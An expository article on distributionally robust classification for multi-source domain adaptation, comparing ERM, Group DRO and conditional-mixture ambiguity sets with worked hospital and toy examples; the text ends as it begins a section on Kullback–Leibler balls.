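# Distributionally robust classification with mixtures of source conditional distributions

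## The problem: a classifier, several sources and an unknown target mix

Distributionally robust classification with mixtures of source conditional distributions is a family of statistical methods for training a classifier on labelled data from several populations and using it on another population whose labels are unknown. These methods estimate how the label depends on the input in each labelled population, then model this relationship in the new population as a mixture of those estimates with unknown weights. They select the classifier with the smallest worst-case loss over a chosen set of weights. The approach belongs to domain adaptation, the part of machine learning that deals with applying a model trained on one population to another, and it takes its worst-case reasoning from robust optimization.

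Suppose five hospitals have records of past admissions that include each patient's test results and whether the patient died within two weeks. A sixth hospital wants to predict such deaths. It has test results for its own patients but no outcomes yet, and nobody knows how its mix of patient types compares with the mix at the other five.

A similar problem arose in Toronto, where Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues trained models to predict death within two weeks from the records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals (*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, 2025). Models trained at academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but models trained at community hospitals did not transfer to academic ones. For patients aged 65 or older, moving a model from community to academic hospitals lowered the AUC by 0.05. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above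 a random negative one.) For younger patients the results were mixed. Community hospitals admit more people from nursing homes, which may be part of the reason, though the study did not isolate the cause.

### Distributions, loss and kinds of shift

Write $X$ for the input (the test results) and $Y$ for the label (died or survived). A *source* is a population with labelled data, and there are $K$ of them, numbered $k$. The *target* is the population in which the classifier has to work, and it supplies inputs only. The *joint distribution* $P_k$ of source $k$ gives the probability of each combination of input and label, and it factors into two parts:

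$$p_k(x,y) = p_k(x)\,p_k(y\mid x).$$

The first factor, the *marginal distribution* of the inputs, describes how common each set of test results is. The second, the *conditional distribution*, gives the probability of each outcome among patients with test results $x$.

A classifier $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ turns an input into a probability for each label. *Cross-entropy loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the label that actually occurred, so a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. The expected loss over a population is the classifier's *risk* there. The usual way to train is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which minimises the average loss $\ell$ over the $n$ training examples:

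$$\min_\theta \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i).$$

This makes sense if future cases come from the same distribution as the training data, but the distribution can change in several ways. In *covariate shift*, only the marginal distribution of the inputs changes. For example, the sixth hospital may have older patients, but a patient with given test results has the same chance of death as anywhere else. The conditional distribution of the outcome given the inputs can also change, so that the same test results go with a different chance of death.

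*Subpopulation shift* starts from a different description. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, define it as a change in proportions alone: the training and test populations both consist of the same subpopulations $P_1,\dots,P_K$, mixed in different amounts. Nothing within any subpopulation moves, and yet the overall conditional distribution usually does. Take a test result that is equally common among patients from home and patients from nursing homes, with a death rate of 10% in the first group and 40% in the second, and suppose the records do not show where a patient came from. If 5% of patients come from nursing homes, the death rate for that test result is $0.95\times 0.10+0.05\times 0.40 = 11.5\%$. If half of them do, it is 25%. (Where a result is commoner in one group, the weights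 in this average also vary with the result.)

Methods for covariate shift therefore do not fit this problem. Methods for label shift do not fit it either, because they assume that the share of each label changes while the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, 2024) makes this point with hospitals whose patient demographics differ and affect both the image and the diagnosis.

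### How average-loss training fails

Suppose we use ERM to choose between two classifiers on the pooled records of the five hospitals, of which 5% concern nursing-home patients. Classifier A relies on a laboratory value that is an excellent predictor for patients from home and a poor one for nursing-home patients. Classifier B does not use it. The table shows errors instead of cross-entropy to keep the arithmetic simple.

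| | Error, patients from home | Error, nursing-home patients | Average error if 5% come from nursing homes | Average error if 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 2% | 40% | 3.9% | 21% |
| Classifier B | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

ERM selects A, and would do so as long as nursing-home patients made up less than about 10.5% of the records. At a hospital where they are half of all patients, A makes more than three times as many errors as B. Kim and colleagues note that with two subpopulations, the rise in a classifier's risk equals the change in the second subpopulation's share times the difference between the classifier's risks on the two. Here the rise is $0.45 \times (0.40-0.02) = 0.171$, which brings A's risk from 3.9% to 21%.

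The gap depends on the training mix. Kim and colleagues prove that the minority's risk minus the majority's, under the classifier that minimises average risk, never decreases as the majority's share grows from one half towards one. The proof uses only the fact that each classifier is the best one for its own proportions. A more lopsided training set therefore tends to widen the gap, and it also leaves more room for the minority's share to rise.

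A classifier's accuracy can be much lower on one group than on average. Waterbirds is an image dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land; only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports that a network trained on it with ERM had 97.3% average test accuracy, but 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Pretrained networks can have the same problem. TabPFN, for example, is pretrained on synthetic tables and predicts from labelled examples given as context. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, two majority groups supplied 90% of those examples and two minority groups the rest, while the test data had all four in equal numbers. Accuracy was about 66% averaged over the groups and about 31% in the worst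 one.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) shows how a hospital mix can produce such a shortcut. The researchers pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and the NIH Clinical Center, where 1.2% did. A network trained on the pool reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, and another network identified which of the two hospitals an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. The researchers then resampled the training data. With equal pneumonia rates at the two hospitals, the network performed about as well in Indiana as on the pooled hospitals. With a ten-fold difference in rates, its AUC rose on the pooled hospitals but not in Indiana.

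### Training for the worst case

*Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) replaces the single training distribution with a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions that the target might have, the *ambiguity set*, and minimises the largest risk over that set:

$$\min_\theta \ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} \ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(X),Y)\big].$$

The problem is like a game in which one player picks the classifier and the other then picks the distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ on which that classifier does worst. The first player's best choice depends on which distributions $\mathcal{Q}$ contains.

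A common choice is a small ball, which contains all distributions within some distance of the training distribution. This suits small disturbances. If a new machine reads every blood value slightly high, the resulting distribution is close to the old one under a distance that measures how far the values have moved. A large change of proportions requires a large ball. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event, and a ball in this distance needs a radius of 0.45 to be sure of including the hospital where half the patients come from nursing homes. In a ball that large, the second player may move 45% of the probability onto any cases, including impossible patients and wrong labels. The worst-case error is then the average error plus 45 percentage points, which is 48.9% for classifier A and 51% for B, so the robust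 method picks A, as ERM did.

The problem extends beyond this example. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) studies f-divergences, a class of distance measures that includes total variation, and finds that in classification the robust solution can be the same classifier that fits the training distribution. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) describes the general dilemma that a ball large enough to contain the relevant shifts may also contain shifts that cannot occur, while a smaller ball may leave out relevant ones.

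*Group DRO* gets round this by building the set out of the groups themselves. Sagawa and colleagues let the second player choose any mixture $\sum_k \beta_k P_k$ of the groups' joint distributions, where the *mixing vector* $\beta$ holds non-negative weights that sum to one. The set of all such vectors is the *simplex*, $\Delta$. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \ \max_{\beta\in\Delta} \ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k\,\mathbb{E}_{P_k}\big[\ell(f_\theta(X),Y)\big] \;=\; \min_\theta \ \max_{k}\ \mathbb{E}_{P_k}\big[\ell(f_\theta(X),Y)\big].$$

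The two sides are equal because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so the second player loses nothing by putting all the weight on one group. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) point out in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* that the proportions can now change enough to give distributions far from the training data in the usual distances, without allowing arbitrary distributions. In the table, A scores 40% and B scores 6%, so Group DRO picks B. If the mix turns out not to have changed, this choice gives an error rate of 6% instead of 3.9%.

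The objective alone guarantees little for a large neural network. A network that fits every training example has almost no training loss in any group, so there is no longer a trade-off between the worst group's loss and the average loss. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise hair colour in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and found the same worst-group test accuracy, 41.1%, for ERM and Group DRO. With a strong penalty on large parameters, Group DRO rose to 86.7% and ERM fell to 37.8%.

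### What unlabelled target data cannot settle

Group DRO does not use inputs from the target. The sixth hospital has plenty of these, and we can use them to estimate the marginal distribution of its inputs, but not the conditional distribution of outcomes given those inputs. For example, patients with a certain test result might die 10% of the time or 40% of the time, and without recorded outcomes the hospital's data would be the same in either case.

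Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a version of this observation for classifiers that return a set of plausible labels. They construct two target populations that agree on all the source data and all the target inputs but assign labels differently in one region. A rule that never sees target labels must behave identically on both, so if it covers every class in both populations, its sets are needlessly large in one of them, however many unlabelled inputs it sees.

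Target labels do help, as does an assumption that ties the target to the sources. Under covariate shift, the target has the same conditional distribution as the sources, so the problem disappears. Tsai and colleagues recover the target's best predictor under the less restrictive assumption that an unobserved variable, such as demographics, accounts for all the differences between hospitals. But they need a noisy measurement of that variable in every hospital, including the target. When the variable has finitely many categories, they also need at least as many sources as categories, along with some technical conditions.

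The methods treated here ask for less and accept a less definite answer. Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, give up on recovering the target's conditional distribution. They hold the target inputs fixed and let the conditional distribution be any mixture

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k\,p_k(y\mid x), \qquad \beta\in\Delta.$$

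It is still an assumption that the target is a mixture of the sources. If patients with some test result die 60% of the time at the sixth hospital, and between 10% and 40% of the time at the other five, no mixture of the five reproduces the target, so the set of mixtures does not contain it.

### Where the methods come from

The idea began in regression. In *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014) sought the linear model that maximizes the variance explained in the group where it explains least. They showed that its coefficients are the point nearest the origin among all mixtures of the groups' coefficient vectors. *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (2020) let the solution depend on the target's inputs. Meanwhile, Sagawa and colleagues had brought Group DRO to neural networks, using mixtures of joint distributions. Wang and colleagues'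 method, DRoL, extended the regression idea from linear models to any machine learning method, with a weighted average of the source models as its solution. In *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced CG-DRO, which keeps the fixed target inputs and the mixtures of conditional distributions but moves to classification, where the convenient formula for the solution is no longer available. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) also address classification in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, but they change the set of possible target distributions by letting the target inputs move a little and keeping the mixing vector within some distance of a reference value. Their method can also run on one dataset by treating random subsamples as separate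 sources. In October 2026, three of the four authors, Kim, Jo and Chae, used the same set to adapt TabPFN.

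## Writing the target conditional as a mixture of the sources

The model of the target introduced above is a *constant-weight mixture*, because the weights on the source conditionals are the same at every input:

$$q(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k\,p_k(y\mid x),\qquad \beta\in\Delta.$$

This is a strong restriction. With two sources, a single weight determines the target's conditional distribution for every input. Suppose the death rate for patients with a severe test result is 10% at one hospital and 40% at the other, and the rates for a milder result are 2% and 20%, respectively. If the target's rate for the severe result is 25%, the weights must be one half each, so its rate for the milder result must be 11%.

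The *conditional set* pairs each such mixture with the target's own input distribution $q(x)$. Training against this set means solving

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\beta\in\Delta}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k\ \mathbb{E}_{X\sim q}\,\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim p_k(\cdot\mid X)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(X),Y)\big].$$

Each expectation is the classifier's risk on a hypothetical population with the target's inputs and source $k$'s labels.

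The model is exact if, for example, the sixth hospital hired its doctors from the other five and assigns them to patients at random, and survival depends on a patient's test results and the practice of the hospital where the doctor trained. Patients then have the same chance $\beta_k$ of being treated in the style of hospital $k$, whatever their test results. The model holds here because the choice of $k$ is independent of $x$. The inputs can be anything, including patients older than those at any of the five hospitals.

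### Mixing whole populations

Subpopulation shift works differently, because there the patients themselves come from the different populations. Suppose a share $\lambda_k$ of the target's patients comes from source $k$. The target's joint distribution is

$$q(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k\,p_k(x)\,p_k(y\mid x),$$

and summing over the labels gives its input distribution, $q(x)=\sum_j\lambda_j\,p_j(x)$. Dividing the joint distribution by the input distribution gives

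$$q(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k(x)\,p_k(y\mid x),\qquad w_k(x)=\frac{\lambda_k\,p_k(x)}{\sum_{j}\lambda_j\,p_j(x)}.$$

This is still a mixture of the source conditionals, but with *input-dependent weights*. By Bayes' rule, $w_k(x)$ is the probability that a target patient with test results $x$ came from source $k$. Its average over all target patients is $\lambda_k$, but at a particular $x$ it can be much larger or smaller. Zhan, Xiong and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula in *Domain Adaptation Optimized for Robustness in Mixture Populations* and point out that the target conditional is not a simple linear combination of the source conditionals with weights $\lambda$.

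In the nursing-home example, suppose half the target's patients come from nursing homes and two test results each have a death rate of 10% among patients from home and 40% among nursing-home patients. If the first result is three times as common among nursing-home patients, then 75% of the target patients with that result come from nursing homes, and the death rate among target patients with that result is 32.5%. If the second is three times as common among patients from home, the nursing-home share is 25% and the death rate is 17.5%, and no single $\beta$ gives both rates.

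When all the sources have the same input distribution, $p_k(x)$ cancels and $w_k(x)=\lambda_k$ for every $x$, so the two kinds of mixture agree. They also agree when all the sources have the same conditional distribution, because the weights then make no difference. Otherwise, a target made up of whole source populations will usually lie outside the conditional set.

### A target that the conditional set misses

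A small artificial example shows what can go wrong. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. In source A, $X=1$ with probability 0.8 and the label is always 1. In source B, $X=1$ with probability 0.2 and the label is always 0. Half of the target's cases come from each source.

In the target, $x=1$ has probability $0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2=0.5$. Source A contributes 80% of the cases with $x=1$, so their label is 1 with probability 0.8. It contributes only 20% of the cases with $x=0$, so their label is 1 with probability 0.2. The label therefore depends on the input, which a constant-weight mixture cannot capture because it gives label 1 the same probability, $\beta_A$, at both inputs.

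There are four classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input:

| Classifier | Largest error over the conditional set | Largest error over Group DRO's joint set | Error on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Always predict 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Predict 1 at $x=1$ and 0 at $x=0$ | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Predict 0 at $x=1$ and 1 at $x=0$ | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

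Under a constant-weight mixture, the classifier in the last row errs with probability $\beta_A$ at $x=1$ and $1-\beta_A$ at $x=0$, which averages to 0.5 for every $\beta_A$. No classifier has a better worst case, because any prediction is wrong under exactly one of the two source conditionals. A classifier's errors under A's labels and B's labels therefore add up to 1, and the larger is at least 0.5. The classifier in the last row is thus an optimal solution to the robust problem, with an apparent guarantee of at most 0.5 error, but its error on the target is 0.8.

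The classifier in the third row is equally optimal and has a target error of 0.2, but the objective does not favor it. Group DRO's set of joint mixtures contains the target, so it selects this classifier, which has an error of 0.2 on both sources and therefore on every mixture of them.

Cross-entropy loss removes the tie, but the outcome is still poor. The robust solution over the conditional set assigns each label probability 0.5 at both inputs, with a loss of 0.69. Group DRO assigns probability 0.8 to the more likely label, with a loss of 0.50.

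If the weights could vary freely with $x$, the set would include the target but would be too large. The second player could choose the more harmful source separately at each input, and all four classifiers would have a worst-case error of 1. The weights $w_k(x)$ vary much less freely because the source input distributions and $\lambda$ determine them completely.

How far the true risk can exceed the apparent guarantee depends on how much the weights vary. At an input $x$, replacing the weights $\lambda$ by $w(x)$ moves at most $\tfrac12\sum_k|w_k(x)-\lambda_k|$ of the label probability. For a loss between 0 and $M$, and with $R_\beta(f)$ for the risk under the constant weights $\beta$, it follows that

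$$R_{\text{target}}(f)\ \le\ \max_{\beta\in\Delta}R_\beta(f)\;+\;M\;\mathbb{E}_{X\sim q}\Big[\tfrac12\sum_{k}|w_k(X)-\lambda_k|\Big].$$

In the example $w_A(x)$ is 0.8 or 0.2 and $\lambda_A$ is 0.5, so the last term is 0.3, which is exactly the gap between 0.5 and 0.8. The term is small when the source of an input is hard to guess, but with high-dimensional inputs the source is often easy to guess. In the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, a network could almost always recognise the hospital, so in a population pooled from those two hospitals $w_k(x)$ would be close to 0 or 1 for nearly every image. If the hospitals contributed equally, the term would be close to 0.5.

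Kim and colleagues justify treating random subsamples of one dataset as sources on the grounds that some subsamples may resemble a single subpopulation. They argue that the procedure is then robust to a target that consists of the same subpopulations in different proportions. But changed proportions lead to constant weights only if the subpopulations have the same or similar input distributions. Their method also lets the target inputs move a little, but this does not help, because the weights on the conditionals remain the same at every input. In the example, no change to the inputs makes the label depend on $x$.

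### The distribution-weighted combination

An older method for handling unknown proportions $\lambda$ uses input-dependent weights. *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2008) combines $K$ already trained predictors $h_k$, each with an expected loss of at most $e$ on its own source, into one predictor that works on the target. It assumes that one function $f$ gives the correct label in every source, and that the target's inputs are a mixture of the sources' inputs.

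A plain weighted average of the source predictors can fail badly, even when each predictor is perfect on its own source. Consider two inputs, $a$ and $b$, with correct labels 1 and 0. One source contains only $a$, and its predictor always outputs 1. The other contains only $b$, and its predictor always outputs 0. An average with weight $z$ on the first predictor outputs $z$ for both inputs, so its error is $1-z$ at $a$ and $z$ at $b$. On an equal mix of the two sources, the mean absolute error is therefore 1/2 for every $z$.

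Their solution is to give each predictor more say on the inputs that are typical of its source:

$$h_z(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{z_k\,p_k(x)}{\sum_j z_j\,p_j(x)}\,h_k(x),\qquad z\in\Delta.$$

This is the *distribution-weighted combination*. On the counterexample it makes no errors, because only one predictor has any weight at each input.

If we know $\lambda$, we can set $z=\lambda$, and the fractions become the weights $w_k(x)$. For a convex loss, the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses, and since $q(x)\,w_k(x)=\lambda_k\,p_k(x)$, the loss on the target is at most $\sum_k\lambda_k e=e$. If we do not know $\lambda$, equal weights $z_k=1/K$ guarantee only that the loss is at most $Ke$. With two sources, the loss can be as high as $2e-e^2$, or 9.75% when each predictor has a loss of 5%.

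Mansour and colleagues prove that for any $\delta>0$ there is a better choice, a single $z$ for which the combination, with a small uniform term added to the densities, has a loss of at most $e+\delta$ on every mixture of the sources. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives a $z$ for which the combination has nearly the same loss on each source. Its loss on the mixture with proportions $z$ is then nearly the same too, and the calculation for known proportions shows that this loss is at most about $e$. The loss on any other mixture is a weighted average of the losses on the sources, so it cannot be much larger. This $z$ is not an estimate of $\lambda$, and finding it requires no data from the target.

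The 2008 proof gives no practical way to compute $z$. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang, 2018) gives a method that looks for the $z$ that minimises the difference between the largest loss on any source and the loss on the mixture with proportions $z$. The method writes the problem in terms of differences of convex functions and solves a sequence of convex approximations. It can stop at a local solution, but the smallest attainable difference is close to zero, so it is easy to check whether a solution is global.

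They tested the combination on three collections of digit images: MNIST, USPS and Street View house numbers. They trained one network on each collection and used 200 labelled images per collection to find $z$. Over the three collections and all their combinations, the distribution-weighted combination averaged 94.7% accuracy, against 84.0% for a plain average of the same networks and 94.6% for a network trained on all the data together. The plain average did worst on the house numbers, with 75.7% against 91.4% for the distribution-weighted combination, because the networks trained on the other two collections are nearly useless there but still get two thirds of the weight.

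The guarantee requires an accurate predictor and a good estimate of the input density for each source, as well as some labelled source data to find $z$. Density estimation is hard when inputs have many dimensions. *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Renyi Divergence* (2012) extends the theory to approximate densities. In *A Discriminative Technique for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2020) avoid estimating the densities separately by training a classifier to tell which source an input came from, using equal numbers of inputs from each. The classifier's probabilities are proportional to $p_k(x)$ at every $x$, so they can replace the densities in the formula. In their experiments, this worked better than density estimation on every task.

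A more serious obstacle is the assumption that all the sources label cases in the same way. This is reasonable for digits, since a picture of a 7 shows a 7 in any collection, but the methods treated here are meant for sources that disagree. For sources A and B above, the predictor "always 1" is perfect on A and "always 0" is perfect on B, so $e=0$. Yet in the target, a case with $x=1$ has label 1 only 80% of the time, and no classifier that uses only $x$ can have a cross-entropy loss below 0.50.

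Hoffman and colleagues have a version whose bound still holds under such disagreement, with weights that depend on the label as well as the input. In the example, it gives both labels probability 1 at $x=1$, so the loss is zero, but the probabilities don't sum to one and so are not a valid prediction. Rescaling them to sum to one makes each 0.5 and the loss $\log 2$. Hoffman and colleagues show that for $K$ sources that disagree, the loss of this rescaled rule can be at least $\log K$, the same as the lower bound for plain averages. They therefore recommend weighting by the input densities alone. With $z_A=z_B=0.5$, that rule predicts the correct probabilities in the example, 0.8 and 0.2. But its general guarantee depends on the divergence between the target's conditional distribution and each source's, which is infinite when a source gives zero probability to a label that occurs in the target,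 as A and B both do.

### The case for the conditional set

Group DRO handles disagreement between sources, but every distribution in the joint set has an input distribution of the form $\sum_k\lambda_k\,p_k(x)$. If the target's patients are older than those of any source, the set does not contain the target, whatever its labels are. Wang and colleagues therefore vary only the unseen conditional distribution. They argue that because the target's inputs are available, there is no need to guard against other input distributions.

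Suppose that 10% of the patients at every source hospital are old, against 80% at the target. Classifier C has an error of 1% on young patients and 30% on old ones, at every source. Classifier D has an error of 5% on both. On the sources C's error is $0.9\times1\%+0.1\times30\%=3.9\%$, so Group DRO prefers it to D. On the target C's error is 24.2% and D's is still 5%. The conditional set assesses both classifiers on the target's own ages and leads to D. (If a classifier could do as well as C on the young and as well as D on the old, the choice would not arise.)

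The two sets coincide when the target and all the sources share one input distribution. Otherwise, neither is better in general. The joint set contains targets composed of source populations, while the conditional set contains targets with new kinds of patients whose labels follow a constant-weight mixture of the source conditionals. A target with both new inputs and weights that vary across inputs may fall outside both sets.

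The constant-weight model goes wrong when the sources' input distributions differ, which is also when the target's inputs carry information about the proportions. In the example with sources A and B, the share of target cases with $x=1$ is $0.2+0.6\lambda_A$, so an observed share of one half means that $\lambda_A=0.5$. If the target is a joint mixture, we could then compute its conditional distribution, and Zhan and colleagues build their method, DORM, around an estimate of this kind. When the sources all have the same input distribution, the target's inputs give no information about $\lambda$, and a worst case over constant weights is a natural response.

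Guo and colleagues compare CG-DRO with Group DRO and ERM in a simulation of that second situation. There are two labels, two sources and four input variables. The inputs in both sources follow a standard normal distribution, while the target inputs have mean $(-1,-1,1,1)$. In each source the label follows a logistic model, with coefficients $(-0.4,-0.4,0.2,0.2)$ in source 1 and $(1,1,0.2,0.2)$ in source 2, so the first two variables have opposite effects in the two sources. The researchers used 4,000 labelled source examples and 10,000 unlabelled target inputs, and varied source 1's share of the labelled examples from 0.1 to 0.9.

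CG-DRO had the lowest worst-case risk at every share. ERM's risk depended heavily on the share, because pooling the data favours whichever source supplies more of it. Group DRO's risk was stable but higher than CG-DRO's. This may be because the sources disagree strongly in the target region, while Group DRO balances their losses mostly on inputs outside it. Based on their coefficients, both source models give label 1 a probability of 0.5 at the centre of the source inputs, but at the centre of the target inputs source 1 gives it 0.77 and source 2 gives it 0.17.

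In further runs, the researchers moved the target's mean to 0.5 in every variable, and Group DRO again had a higher worst-case risk. When the target had the same inputs as the sources, the two methods were nearly identical, as the theory predicts.

All these comparisons score methods by their largest cross-entropy loss over the conditional set, which is what CG-DRO minimises. A lower loss confirms that the algorithm works and that using the target's inputs changes the solution appreciably, but it is weak evidence that CG-DRO would predict better for a real target. The comparisons also leave out the difficult case, because both sources have the same input distribution. Any mixture of the two populations therefore has constant weights, so a failure like the one with sources A and B could not have occurred.

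## Ambiguity sets over the mixing vector

The conditional set allows every mixing vector in the simplex, so it includes a target with the same conditional distribution as the worst source. This may be too cautious, so we can instead take the worst case over a smaller set $B$ of mixing vectors.

Fix a classifier and write $L_k$ for its risk on the target's inputs with source $k$'s labels. The expected loss at an input is the sum, over the labels, of each label's probability times its loss. Mixing the probabilities with weights $\beta$ therefore mixes the expected losses with the same weights:

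$$R_\beta(f_\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k L_k=\beta\cdot L.$$

The risk is linear in $\beta$, however complicated the classifier is. The second player needs only the $K$ numbers $L_1,\dots,L_K$ to find the worst mixture. (These numbers change as $\theta$ changes, so training has to keep updating $\beta$.)

Guo and colleagues use the full simplex, where the worst-case mixture puts all its weight on one source, for the same reason as in Group DRO. If three sources have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the worst-case loss is 0.8, with all the weight on the third source. It would also be 0.8 if all three losses were 0.8, because the smaller losses have no influence. With a restricted set, the smaller losses also affect the worst case.

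### A Euclidean ball around the reference vector

Wang and colleagues in regression and Kim and colleagues in classification both offer the set

$$B=\{\beta\in\Delta:\ \|\beta-\bar\beta\|_2\le\varepsilon_2\},$$

where $\bar\beta$ is a *reference vector*, our best guess at the weights. Kim and colleagues suggest weights proportional to the sources' sample sizes when there is no better guess. Their own sources are equally large, so they use uniform weights.

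To find the worst $\beta$, write $\beta=\bar\beta+d$. Both vectors sum to one, so the entries of $d$ sum to zero, and subtracting the same constant from every loss leaves $d\cdot L$ unchanged. We subtract the plain average $m=\frac1K\sum_k L_k$ and call the result the centred loss vector, $c=L-m\mathbf{1}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\beta\cdot L=\bar\beta\cdot L+d\cdot c\ \le\ \bar\beta\cdot L+\varepsilon_2\|c\|_2,$$

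with equality when $d$ has length $\varepsilon_2$ and points in the direction of $c$. As long as this leaves no weight negative, we have

$$\beta_k=\bar\beta_k+\varepsilon_2\frac{L_k-m}{\|c\|_2},\qquad \max_{\beta\in B}\beta\cdot L=\bar\beta\cdot L+\varepsilon_2\|c\|_2.$$

For the losses (0.2, 0.5, 0.8), $c=(-0.3,0,0.3)$ and its norm is 0.424. With uniform $\bar\beta$ and $\varepsilon_2=0.2$, the worst loss is $0.5+0.2\times0.424\approx0.585$, and the weights that give it are about 0.192, 0.333 and 0.475.

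The radius thus determines how much the objective penalizes uneven performance. A classifier with a loss of 0.6 on every source has a lower worst-case loss than this one over the full simplex (0.6 against 0.8), but a higher one over the ball of radius 0.2 (0.6 against 0.585). The ranking switches at a radius of about 0.24.

In the example, the first source's weight reaches zero at $\varepsilon_2=0.47$. For larger $\varepsilon_2$, the second player can only move weight from the second source to the third, so the worst loss rises more slowly. At $\varepsilon_2=0.6$ the worst loss is 0.743, and the formula gives 0.755, still a valid upper bound. In general, the worst weights have the form $\beta_k=\max\{0,\ \bar\beta_k+(L_k-\nu)/t\}$, where $\nu$ is chosen to make them sum to one and $t$ to put them at distance $\varepsilon_2$ from $\bar\beta$. Once the ball is large enough to contain the vector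 that puts all the weight on the source with the largest loss, that vector is the solution.

The ball contains the whole simplex as soon as it contains every corner. The squared distance from the uniform vector to a corner is

$$\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)^2+(K-1)\frac1{K^2}=1-\frac1K,$$

so the restriction disappears at $\varepsilon_2=\sqrt{1-1/K}$. This is 0.82 for three sources and 0.95 for ten. Kim and colleagues use ten and try the radii 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, the last of which is therefore the full simplex. What the others allow is easier to see in terms of weights. A single source can have a weight of at most $1/K+\varepsilon_2\sqrt{1-1/K}$, and an equal mixture of $j$ sources lies in the ball if $1/j-1/K\le\varepsilon_2^2$.

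| $\varepsilon_2$, with ten sources and uniform $\bar\beta$ | Largest possible weight on one source | Smallest number of sources that can share the weight equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

The effect of a given radius depends on the number of sources. With three, a radius of 0.2 lets one source have half the weight. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scales the radius as $c\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of sources and $c$ is between 0 and 1, but the effect of a given $c$ still depends on $K$. In the paper's simulation with four groups, the ball around uniform weights covers the simplex once $c$ reaches 0.43, and larger values change nothing. With ten groups, this would happen at 0.3.

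### Balls that measure relative change

A Euclidean ball treats a rise from 1% to 11% like a rise from 40% to 50%. The chi-squared divergence instead divides each squared change by the reference weight, which gives the set

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{(\beta_k-\bar\beta_k)^2}{\bar\beta_k}\le\delta.$$

For mixtures of groups, *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* derives the worst loss over this set when $\delta$ is small. It is $\bar\beta\cdot L+\sqrt{\delta}\,\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the source losses under the weights $\bar\beta$. The worst weights are

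$$\beta_k=\bar\beta_k\Big(1+\sqrt\delta\,\frac{L_k-\bar\beta\cdot L}{\sigma}\Big).$$

With uniform reference weights, the chi-squared ball is the Euclidean ball with $\delta=K\varepsilon_2^2$. With uneven weights, the two balls can differ a lot. Suppose one of three sources has a reference weight of 1%. A Euclidean ball of radius 0.2 lets that weight rise to about 17%, if the other two weights are both large enough to offset the increase. The chi-squared ball with $\delta=3\times0.2^2=0.12$ lets it rise to about 4%.

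Measuring change by chi-squared divergence has a statistical justification. In *federated learning*, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train one model without pooling their data. In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) train for the worst mixture of the clients' joint distributions, with the clients' shares of the data as the reference. When $n$ examples are reweighted to a mixture at chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ from those shares, the factor $1+\chi^2$ in their error bound has the same effect as reducing the sample to $n/(1+\chi^2)$ examples. For example, putting all the weight on a client that holds 10 of 1,000 examples reduces the effective sample size to 10. They therefore penalise the divergence during training, and suggest clustering the clients when there are very many.

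The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL) also measures relative change, and gives the set

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k\log\frac{\beta_k}{\bar\beta_k}\le\rho.$$

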